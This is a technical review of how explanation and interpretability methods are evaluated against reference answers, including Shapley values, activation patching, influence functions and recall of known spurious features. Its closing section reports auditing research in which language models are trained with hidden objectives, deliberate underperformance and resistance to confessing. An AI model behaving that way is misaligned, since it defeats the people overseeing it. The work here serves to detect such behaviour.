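| The first 19 exactly right, the twentieth concept in last place | 0.049 | 19 |
| Random order (average) | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The third list is by far the best of these for most purposes, since it has 19 correct concepts in the correct order. It scores worse than the nonsense list because one concept has fallen 710 places, and $710/730$ divided by 20 is 0.049. The measure penalizes a single large fall more than filling the top of the list with wrong concepts.

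So the comparison behaves like a recall check. It measures whether the concepts that the oracle ranks as important are near the top of the candidate's list, and "near" is a loose standard in a list of 730. Each false concept at the front lowers the score by only 1/730. With ten times as many concepts, the same 20 nonsense entries would lower it by a tenth as much.

There is no sign that U-ACE or any of the others produced a list like this. The example shows only that a good score doesn't rule it out. The simplest fix is to compare in the other direction too, by looking up the candidate's top 20 in the oracle's list. If the nonsense concepts fall at random among the oracle's lower ranks, their positions in the two lists differ by about half the list's length, and the score rises from 0.027 to about 0.5. Top-20 overlap, which Piratla and colleagues used for the birds, also reveals the problem.

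### When a flawed oracle is good enough

A defender of the oracle can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the oracle is adequate for comparing methods. The comparison is meant to find the best of four methods, and an inaccurate oracle can still do that if its errors affect all four in the same way.

This defence is sound under one condition, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose the oracle puts a share $e$ of concept pairs in the wrong order and a candidate puts a share $d$ in the wrong order. They disagree about a pair when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the distance between them is

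$$d(1-e) + (1-d)e = e + (1-2e)\,d$$

If the oracle is wrong about 30 percent of pairs, a good candidate that is wrong about 20 percent has a measured distance of 0.38, and a poor one that is wrong about 40 percent has a distance of 0.46. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, but the order stays the same, as it would for any oracle error rate $e$ below one half. On this view, we would expect a noisy reference to give measured distances near 0.5 even if the methods were decent.

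This requires the candidates' mistakes to be independent of the oracle's. Another poor candidate might also be wrong about 40 percent of pairs, but share all of the oracle's mistakes. It would disagree with the oracle only on the 10 percent of pairs that it gets wrong and the oracle gets right, so its measured distance would be 0.10. That is much lower than the good candidate's distance, although this candidate makes twice as many mistakes.

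The oracle and the candidate methods are likely to share some mistakes. O-CBM, Y-CBM and U-ACE all fit a weighted sum of concept scores, as the oracle does, so none of them can express a concept that matters only in combination with another. Suppose a logit is high when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present in half of the photographs, independently of the other. The best linear fit gives both concepts a weight of zero, so the oracle and the linear methods would all treat them as irrelevant, even though together they completely determine the logit. The candidates also use the same photographs as the oracle, so any accidental association in those photographs, such as dogs in corn fields, can affect both the oracle and the candidates.

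Like the oracle, TCAV uses human labels, but it doesn't use a weighted sum. The other three methods use a weighted sum, as the oracle does, but take their concept scores from CLIP. These similarities could bias the evaluation toward TCAV or toward the other three, and the direction could differ between scenes and birds.

Several checks, most of them easy to run, would help settle the matter. The evaluator could compute each candidate on ADE20K and compare it with an oracle fitted on PASCAL, so that the two no longer share the quirks of one set of photographs. Replacing the oracle's weighted sum with a reference that allows combinations of concepts would show whether the linear methods had scored well because the oracle was also linear. Fitting the oracle separately to two random halves of the same dataset would show how well it agrees with itself, and no candidate can be expected to agree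 with it much better than that.

The most informative check uses a model whose important concept is known in advance. Piratla and colleagues have such a test, with a tag planted in the training images. An evaluator could score both the oracle and the candidate methods on it, to estimate how often the oracle is wrong and to see whether the methods rank in the same order as they did against the oracle. If the order differs, the evaluator should trust the ranking based on the known concept.

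## References made by exact computation, retraining or intervention

A reference can come from computation instead of human labels. Many explanation methods save computation by estimating a number that an evaluator could get exactly by running or retraining the network enough times. An evaluator who does the full computation, even on just a small model or a few inputs, can measure how far the estimate is from the exact answer.

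What that distance means depends on what the reference computes. Write $\hat q$ for a method's score, $q$ for the quantity the method was designed to estimate, and $r$ for the reference. Then

$$\hat q - r = (\hat q - q) + (q - r)$$

The first bracket is approximation error, which a better approximation reduces, while the second is a difference in what is being measured, which remains even if the method computes $q$ exactly. If the reference computes $q$ itself, the second bracket is zero and the whole distance is approximation error. If the reference measures something else that people consider closer to the truth, the distance includes both terms, which can partly cancel. Suppose $\hat q = 5$, $q = 7$ and $r = 4$. The method is 1 away from the reference, and removing its approximation error would increase that distance to 3.

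### Exact Shapley values

SHAP's scores estimate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when we add it to the features already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

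Suppose feature A adds 2 to a score, feature C adds 3, and having both A and B adds another 6. An input with all three features scores 11.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (exact Shapley value) | 5 | 3 | 3 |

This takes the model's output on all 8 subsets of the features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that the exact problem is #P-hard in general, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every model. Sampling $T$ random orders needs only about $Tn$ evaluations for $n$ features. The estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains for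 the case where the features are training examples and each evaluation means training a model. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as much computation.

In the example, sampling only the order A, B, C gives scores of 2, 6 and 3, which wrongly puts B first. Averaging these with the scores from the reverse order, C, B, A, gives the exact values of 5, 3 and 3. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that one order and its reverse are enough to get the exact values when features interact at most in pairs. If we add a bonus of 6 for having all three features, the exact values become 7, 5 and 5, but the same two orders give 8, 3 and 6.

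These distances measure only approximation error if every method uses the same $v$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) requires this in its benchmarks. Every method explains the same value function on the same model and inputs, so the methods can differ only in accuracy and in how much computation they need. For models too large for an independent reference, it checks whether the scores add up to the right total, as exact Shapley values must. This is a reasonable test of software meant to compute exact values, but it would be a poor test of sampling, because inaccurate scores such as 2, 6 and 3 can also add up to the correct total of 11.

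Sometimes the value function is itself an estimate. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) trains a model to predict how useful different selections of context would be, then computes Shapley values from the predictions. If no prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, and no item changes the value by more than $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error for each of the $n$ items is at most

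$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\epsilon$$

where $M$ is the number of sampled orders. Take $B=1$, 20 items, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. With 1,000 orders the bound is about 0.12 + 0.10, and with 100,000 it is about 0.01 + 0.10. Past a certain point, more sampling gives a more precise answer to a slightly wrong question.

Exact computation also doesn't determine what "absent" should mean. Suppose the reference profile in the three-feature example already has B, so that removing B changes nothing. The exact values are then 8, 0 and 3 instead of 5, 3 and 3, for the same model and input. An evaluator who compares a method using one profile with a reference using the other will count a difference in meaning as error. This can happen by accident. *Shapley Values* mentions that TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, usually gives different results from the sampling versions.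 Anyone using it as a reference for them should first check that the value functions match.

### Patching every component

Activation patching is the usual exact reference for the internal parts of a language model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use it to find the components that make a model complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". They run a second prompt about Beijing and China and store every activation. Then they rerun the Barcelona prompt once for each component, overwriting only that component's activation with its stored value. They measure the component's importance by how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes.

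The cost is one run per component for each pair of prompts. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, by assuming that the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes in a straight line:

$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{Beijing}} - n_{\text{Barcelona}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

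The slope comes from the Barcelona run. Both methods aim at the same quantity, so again any distance between them is error.

Kramár and colleagues found that the shortcut misses important components in two situations, saturation and cancellation. For saturation, suppose an attention weight, which controls how much the model draws on an earlier word, is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and patching changes $s$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the curve's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so a straight-line estimate from that point predicts a fall of 0.02. For cancellation, suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives −9.9, which reduces the estimated total to 0.1.

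They correct the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward runs. They correct the second by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. The two effects then do not cancel in all of the estimates.

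False reports need no such correction, because the researchers sort the components by estimated importance and patch them exactly, starting at the top. If a component's estimate was too high, one exact run reveals the error. A missed component sits far down the list, where nobody checks. They therefore score a method by the total number of runs it takes to find and verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects. On models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections improved it further. Only a small minority of components were still missed.

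Repeatedly patching random subsets of components together can limit how large an effect might remain among the unchecked components lower on a ranked list. For each unchecked component, the procedure compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't. If the difference is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, a one-sided test at the 99 percent level rules out a true effect above about $0.02 + 2.33\times 0.01 = 0.043$. The largest such limit among all the unchecked components is the bound on what the ranking has missed. This bound relies on effects roughly adding up when several components change at once, and on the averages being close to normally distributed. In one test, the approximate method used for the ranking had missed a component with a large effect, and the procedure found it reasonably early.

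Verification removes only reports that are false by the standard of patching, which can miss components the model depends on. A component that recognises "this is a question about a country" has the same activation in the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, so patching it changes nothing and its exact effect is zero, however much the model depends on it. It would have a large effect if the second prompt were about, say, a recipe. Kramár and colleagues also point out that later components may compensate when an earlier one changes, which lowers the earlier one's measured effect, and that averaging over many prompts can hide a component that matters for only one name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context, and recommends combining patching with deletion, fresh prompts and control patches to unrelated parts.

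Later work has mostly tried to approximate the same reference more closely. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from another attribution method, with similar compute, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses some exact patches to estimate attribution patching's typical errors, then corrects the scores of unpatched components. Exact patching is still sometimes necessary. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models fail to balance parentheses, returned to it for attention heads after the approximations failed to produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness scores.

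Even perfect estimates of each component's effect wouldn't guarantee a good circuit, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* acknowledges. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, each has an exact effect of zero, so a circuit built from the top of the exact list would leave out both.

### Retraining without one example

Some explanations trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The natural reference is leave-one-out retraining: delete one training example, train the model again and see what changes. The cheap substitute is the influence function, which estimates the new parameters from the old ones $\theta$ without retraining:

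$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $z$ is the deleted example, and $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around $\theta$. The estimate is close to the result of retraining for simple models such as regularised logistic regression, but the match is often poor for neural networks, and earlier researchers concluded that influence functions were fragile.

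*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts, and calls three of them gaps and two of them errors. The first gap arises because retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones, and a network with many equally good solutions may end up at a different one. The second arises because, in practice, people add a damping term so that they can invert $H$, and adding this term is equivalent to penalising moves away from $\theta$. The third arises because people usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the network even if no data is deleted. The two errors come from the straight-line approximation and the imprecise inversion of $H$.

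Removing the gaps leaves a different reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained network and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\mathcal{L}(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data, the second pushes the network to do worse on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Roughly, it asks how the network would change if it had to forget $z$ and otherwise stay as it is.

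The researchers deleted twenty random examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with each reference. "Fresh" means retraining from the original starting point, and "continued" means continuing to train the finished network.

| Network | Fresh retraining | Continued training | PBRF | PBRF, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
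| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With only twenty points, unrelated numbers often have correlations of 0.2 or 0.3, so the first two columns show little sign of a relationship. The correlations in the PBRF columns are much higher, though LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people thought they were estimating.

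Bae and colleagues built the PBRF to be what the formula approximates, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising, and redefining a method's target to rescue it is somewhat suspicious. But the size of the remaining error was an open question, and it turned out to be small. The new reference also helps with engineering, because someone who improves the inversion of $H$ can now measure the improvement without three unrelated gaps obscuring it. Bae and colleagues argue that typical uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining, which seems right for those uses. But someone who wants to know whether the model would have behaved the same if their document had never been in the training data is asking about retraining, and for them the gaps are as bad as errors.

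Retraining is also an unreliable reference. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the leave-one-out effect as highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. Suppose a network's loss on a query varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and deleting an example raises the average loss by 0.001. Averaging 50 independent comparisons of runs with and without the example leaves a standard error of 0.002, twice the effect. The remedy is to give both runs in each comparison the same random choices. If this reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.002, the standard error after 50 comparisons falls to 0.0003.

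*LoRIF* (2026) measures the effects of individual training examples by retraining a small GPT-2 without them. For each of 50 random seeds, it trains one model on all 1,024 text sequences and 50 models that each leave out a different chosen sequence, with the same initial weights and data order within a seed. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore takes 2,550 training runs. This gives a much better reference than a single retraining, but it would take too much compute to be practical for a large model.

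Even without noise, retraining with one example deleted would miss effects that belong to groups. If a sentence appears twice in the training data, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so both copies get an exact score near zero even if the model learned a fact only from that sentence. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) estimates the effect of deleting a group by adding up more accurate estimates for its members. This helps when the members act separately, but the estimates for two duplicates still add up to almost zero, so the sum misses their joint effect.

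### Texts rewritten to change one concept

The influence-function dispute began when a reference that researchers had taken for the exact answer turned out to measure something else. With concepts in text, researchers know from the start that the reference and the methods measure different things. They can't delete a concept such as "good food" from a restaurant review as they would a word, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite the reviews for *CEBaB*.

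Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each edit and keeping the rest the same. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might become one that complains about both. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other workers then labelled each text, and for 99 percent of the edits the majority label matched the intended change. The reference effect on a model $f$ is $f(x') - f(x)$, where $x$ is the original review and $x'$ is the edited one. An explanation method predicts this difference without seeing $x'$, and its error is the average distance between prediction and reference.

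For the most part, the best method on a BERT sentiment classifier was a baseline with almost no theory behind it. It finds another real review that appears to have the desired combination of aspects, runs the model on that review and takes the difference between the two outputs. TCAV and most of the other published methods did worse.

TCAV's poor result is partly due to a difference in what is being measured. The classifier's rating fell by 1.90 stars on average when reviewers' praise of the food became a complaint, and by 0.82 when the food went unmentioned. TCAV measures the model's sensitivity to a small step along a concept direction. It has no input specifying which of the two changes to predict, so it gives the same answer for both and can't be right about both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline had information that TCAV lacked. The comparison shows that TCAV's scores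 are a bad guide to what happens when a review changes, but it doesn't show that TCAV measures its own quantity badly.

Running the model on both texts gives the exact effect of swapping one for the other. But this reference may not isolate the effect of what a review says about the food, because people had to rewrite many of the reviews heavily and may have changed other things too.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, call such human edits an imperfect proxy and replace them with texts from a process they control completely. For job applicants, for example, they write down a causal model in which gender affects education and work experience, and these affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o turns each set of values into a personal statement, following a fixed template and persona. To make a counterfactual, they change one value, update everything that depends on it, and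 have GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same template and persona and no randomness, which makes the reference effect exact within this artificial world.

They tested methods on three such datasets and five models. The error column below shows the average of three distance measures. The order column shows how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on an output, where guessing would score about 0.5.

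| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity from a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Matching, like the simple baseline, finds an existing text that resembles the counterfactual. Earlier researchers had found that rewriting by a language model did better than matching on the restaurant reviews. Here the rewriting did worse than matching and got the order right about as often as a coin flip would. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a text, which helps when the reference was made by a person but not by a causal process.

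Two references for "the effect of a concept" rank the same methods in opposite orders, and the newer one, *LIBERTy*, may not be better for every purpose. When *LIBERTy* changes an applicant's gender, the education and work history can change too. An employer checking a screening model for discrimination would probably want to change the gender and hold the qualifications fixed, which is closer to what a human editor does. The texts are also synthetic, and GPT-4o, which wrote them, is one of the five models studied. The best method did far better on a small fine-tuned classifier (an error of 0.16) than on GPT-4o (0.48), so the average error depends a lot on which models the researchers chose.

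*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses interventions to test the reasons language models give for their answers. It edits the concepts in a question, estimates how much each edit changes the answer, and compares these effects with the stated reasons. It reports a 90 percent credible interval for each effect, which makes it easier to tell a real mismatch from noise in the estimates. The edits only remove concepts from medical questions, but they also replace concepts in questions about social bias, so "effect" means something slightly different for the two sets of questions.

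### Dictionaries built from labels

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem inside the network, because there is no list of true features to compare their dictionaries with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used labels to build a second dictionary as a reference.

The researchers used a task that others had already analyzed in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The researchers used labelled prompts to compute a feature for each value of each attribute, so that a sum of a few features approximates the model's activation.

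The researchers tested this dictionary before using it as a standard, whereas no one tested the lasso oracle. They replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task, and removed the reconstructions to see whether it failed. They also tried to change the model's answer by editing a few features, and checked whether the features' meanings fitted their effects. The labelled dictionary did well on all of these tests, and the researchers then ran the same tests on autoencoders.

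The editing test has the advantage of not requiring the autoencoder to use human concepts. To change "Mary" to "Anna" in an activation, the evaluator searches for the smallest set of features to remove and add, whatever they mean. The edit should produce the same behaviour as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt that contains "Anna". The number of edited features matters because replacing everything would also reach this target. The labelled dictionary needs one feature removed and one added, while an autoencoder that has split "Mary" into several features needs more changes.

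Autoencoders found interpretable features for the task, but they were worse than the labelled dictionary for controlling the model. Those trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer edits than those trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues traced some of the weaker control to two effects of training, which they reproduced in toy models. An autoencoder may learn only the stronger of two relevant attributes, even when it is only slightly stronger, and it may split a binary attribute into many features with no clear meaning.

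The control test ignores what the features stand for, so a difference in meaning can't easily explain the shortfall there. A low interpretability score is weaker evidence because, as the researchers warn, a useful dictionary might not match the attributes people chose.

Their reference also depends on unusually simple data, in which the prompts vary in only a few known ways, and on earlier work that showed which of these the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes unsupervised dictionary learning as a search for directions without a predefined list of properties. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so nobody could build the labelled dictionary for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead evaluates autoencoders on synthetic data.

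## Recall: finding what is known to matter

A reference ranking takes so much labelling or computation because it has to cover every concept. If people already know one thing a model relies on, a much simpler test is to check whether an explanation method reports it.

Let $R$ be the set of concepts that truly matter for an output, and $L_k$ the first $k$ concepts in a method's list. Recall at $k$ is the share of the important concepts that appear among those $k$:

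$$\mathrm{recall@}k = \frac{|R\cap L_k|}{|R|}$$

If snow, dog and tree are what matters and a method's top five are sled, snow, fur, tree and lamp, its recall at 5 is 2/3.

Usually nobody knows all of $R$. But an evaluator who knows one member can check whether a method's list contains it, and repeating this check over many classes gives the method's hit rate on features of that kind. To measure precision, the evaluator would have to judge every concept the method reports, and knowing one feature is enough to judge only one of them.

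### Forty classes of photographs

Piratla and colleagues tested recall on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. ImageNet has no concept labels, so they could compute neither their oracle nor TCAV. They took their answer key from *Salient ImageNet*, in which Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for "spurious" features. These are things that tend to appear with an object but are not part of it, such as a door in photographs of doormats.

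The candidate concepts were 2,020 words from the notes of Singla and Feizi's annotators. Piratla and colleagues picked 40 classes at random from those with a known spurious feature, and for each class listed by hand the words that would count as naming that feature. The table shows the number of classes, out of 40, for which each method had at least one of these words in its top $k$. The last column gives the average for random lists.

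| $k$ | U-ACE | Y-CBM | O-CBM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 22 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 33 | 28 | 23 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 36 | 29 | 31 | 4.3 |

The chance level depends on how many words count. Fifty random words out of 2,020 include one particular word 2.5 percent of the time, which would give one class in 40. If any of five words counts, the probability is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{50}{2020}\Big)^5 \approx 0.12$$

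or about five classes in 40. The real key accepts one word for "shovel" (snow) and eight for "ice lolly" (mouth, eyes, lips and so on), with 181 in total, and this gives the 4.3 in the table. All three methods do far better than that.

The differences between the methods are less certain. U-ACE hit 36 of 40 classes, or 90 percent (95 percent interval 77 to 96), and O-CBM hit 31, or 78 percent (62 to 88). Because both methods explained the same 40 classes, we should compare them class by class instead of relying on the overlap between these intervals, but the published counts don't show which classes each method hit. In the best case for U-ACE, it hit every class O-CBM hit and five more. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Any other split with the same totals would be weaker evidence.

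The top-50 results don't establish that U-ACE finds more known features than O-CBM. The gap at $k=10$, 25 classes against 14, is much harder to attribute to chance. The pattern reverses against Y-CBM, which U-ACE leads by only three classes at $k=10$ but by seven at $k=50$.

### Perfect recall without looking at the model

A method that reports every concept has perfect recall. With $k=2{,}020$, all three methods would score 40 out of 40, and so would an alphabetical list of the concepts. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their experiment "only quantified recall of the spurious feature with only anecdotal evidence for precision". Some of that evidence is odd. For "volleyball", Y-CBM's list included "setter", which counts as a hit, but also "airship", which did not lower its score.

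Keeping $k$ small stops a method from scoring well by reporting everything, but it can still score well by reporting common things, because many of the accepted words name things that appear in all sorts of photographs. For example, the same ten words used for every class (water, person, green, player, face, snow, door, sky, flower, food) include an accepted word for 36 of the 40 classes. That matches U-ACE's top-50 score with a fifth of the words. Adding window, net, sand and chair raises the score to 40 out of 40.

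That list isn't a fair comparison, because nobody could have written it without seeing the answers. But it has no connection with the ResNet-18 and would score the same on any other network. A method could therefore get a high hit rate on this test simply by favouring common words. Comparing it with the chance level for random lists doesn't rule this out, because those lists contain mostly uncommon words.

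A better comparison would score each class's list against the accepted words for a different class. For example, the evaluator would count a hit if U-ACE's top 50 for "padlock" contained a word accepted for "albatross". If the lists contained a word accepted for another class nearly as often as one accepted for their own, the original hits would be little evidence that U-ACE finds what matters to a particular class. Some pairs of classes, such as "dogsled" and "ski", share real features, so the evaluator would have to average over many mismatched pairs. The comparison could reuse the lists that Piratla and colleagues already had.

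The vocabulary also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The words came from notes about ImageNet's visual features, including the spurious ones, so the right answer was always among the candidates. Someone explaining a new network has to supply the candidate words, and this kind of method can't return a concept that isn't on the list.

### Does the network use the known features?

Singla and Feizi found their features in a different network, a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to mislead it. They chose it because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the class score, measured by average activation times weight. Crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and said whether that region was part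 of the object, a separate object or background. A majority of five workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, across 93 classes.

This answer key was produced by an explanation method followed by human inspection, so it is more like an oracle than ground truth. The two researchers also tested whether ordinary networks depended on the features, by adding noise to the highlighted regions and measuring how far accuracy fell. For photographs of drakes, noise on any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Three other standard networks were also about as sensitive to the spurious regions as to the objects.

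None of the four was the ResNet-18 that Piratla and colleagues explained. The ResNet-18 learned from the same photographs, so it probably picked up many of the same shortcuts, but the answer key depends on that assumption. Suppose the ResNet-18 uses the known feature in only 30 of the 40 classes. Then a perfect method would have no reason to report it in the other ten, and at least six of U-ACE's 36 hits would be mistakes that the test counts as correct. This is easy to fix, because Singla and Feizi's dataset includes 65 photographs for each feature with the region marked. An evaluator could add noise to those regions, run the ResNet-18 and keep only the classes where its accuracy drops.

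Researchers have more control when they plant the feature themselves. In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues pasted a letter, U or Z, into the corner of each photograph and trained small networks to tell cars from planes. Every car had a U in the first training set, half did in the second, and none did in the third. The importance of "U" for the label "car" should therefore fall from the first network to the third, and it did for U-ACE and all the methods it was compared with. Because every method passed, the test can't rank them, though it could still expose a badly broken method.

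A model may ignore a planted feature, as the first section explained, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the reliance directly. In training, the planted signal appears with one class. They add the signal to images that the network assigns to other classes and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They treat a network as relying on the signal only if this happens more than 85 percent of the time. They also train clean networks, for which the figure is below 10 percent for every signal and class.

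### Features nobody knew to look for

Recall on known features is useful mainly for estimating how well a method would find unknown ones. The estimate is likely to be too high, because the known features are the ones that were easy for people to find, and a method may find those easily too.

Suppose a network relies on ten features, six obvious and four subtle, and people have discovered only the obvious ones. A method that finds 90 percent of the obvious features and 10 percent of the subtle ones has a measured recall of 0.9, but its true recall is $0.6\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.1 = 0.58$.

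Singla and Feizi's key has this bias, as they more or less acknowledge. Their procedure may miss features with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender. They also looked at only five neurons per class and found more spurious ones ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, which suggests that they would have found others further down the ranking.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how well interpretability methods detect known and unknown signals. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. When the signal was known, the evaluator explained images that contained it and compared the explanations with a map that highlighted only the signal. TCAV and the attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes this way, but did less well on the blur.

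In the unknown case, the evaluator has only ordinary images without the signal, and checks whether explanations of the affected network look different from explanations of a clean one. If they look alike, a user can't tell from them that anything is wrong. None of the methods reliably revealed that the network relied on the signal. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been told about the possible signals could not detect this reliance with any of the explanations.

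That is a serious result for anyone who hopes to use these methods for discovery. TCAV succeeds with the tag only if somebody thinks of tags, collects examples of them and tests the right class. It is then useful for confirming what that person already suspected.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. They trained 100 networks with a planted signal and 100 without, generated explanations from 70 of each, and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. They then tested the classifier on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time. On images from a dataset of simple shapes that belonged to the affected class but lacked the signal, the classifier was right for 84 to 94 percent of heatmaps and lists of influential training examples, and for 62 to 65 percent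 of concept explanations. So the explanations contain traces of the signal even when the image lacks it, though people often can't see them.

The result rules out the idea that the explanations contain no information, but it does not seem to count as success on unknown signals. The classifier had learned from 70 labelled networks with the same planted signal, and a person looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

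Cardozo and colleagues also found that, in a toy version of the test, the known-signal score barely distinguished a heatmap of pure noise (0.965) from an ideal heatmap (1). Their own score separated the two clearly, at 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal heatmap. The high known-signal score for noise may come from how they computed image similarity, since Adebayo and colleagues report values near zero for pairs of random images. Whatever the cause, evaluators should run a noise explanation through any recall test before they trust the scores.

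### Behaviours trained into language models

Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. They train a model to misbehave in a specific way, then see whether a person or a tool can discover the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only in response to a particular trigger, it is called a trojan or backdoor.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Exercises with people are hard to repeat because someone who already knows the secret can't search for it again.

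*AuditBench* replaces the people with an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target and can use one extra tool. It has 56 target models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The researchers also trained the targets not to confess. The agent investigates, then writes down ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. This is recall at 10 with one relevant item, so nine of the guesses can be wrong without lowering the score.

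With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or alter the target's activations helped on some targets and hurt on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse when it used these tools.

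As with the fixed word list, ten fixed guesses that name ten of the 14 behaviours would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71 percent, without any contact with a model. The agent can't do this on purpose because it doesn't know the 14 behaviours, but some of them are familiar chatbot faults. Having the agent guess without access to the target would show how much of the 35.5 percent comes from general knowledge of chatbots.

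*AuditBench* doesn't score false reports, but they did affect its results. One tool alters the target's activations to make it more honest, and the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. An investigator with a limited budget misses real discoveries by following false leads, so a recall score can reflect some of the harm done by false reports, provided that someone has to act on them before the scoring.

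Scoring the wrong guesses directly would be difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the original model's existing quirks, so the agent may report one of those, and its guess would be true even though it doesn't match the planted behaviour. They also warn that narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, which is the same bias towards conspicuous features as before.

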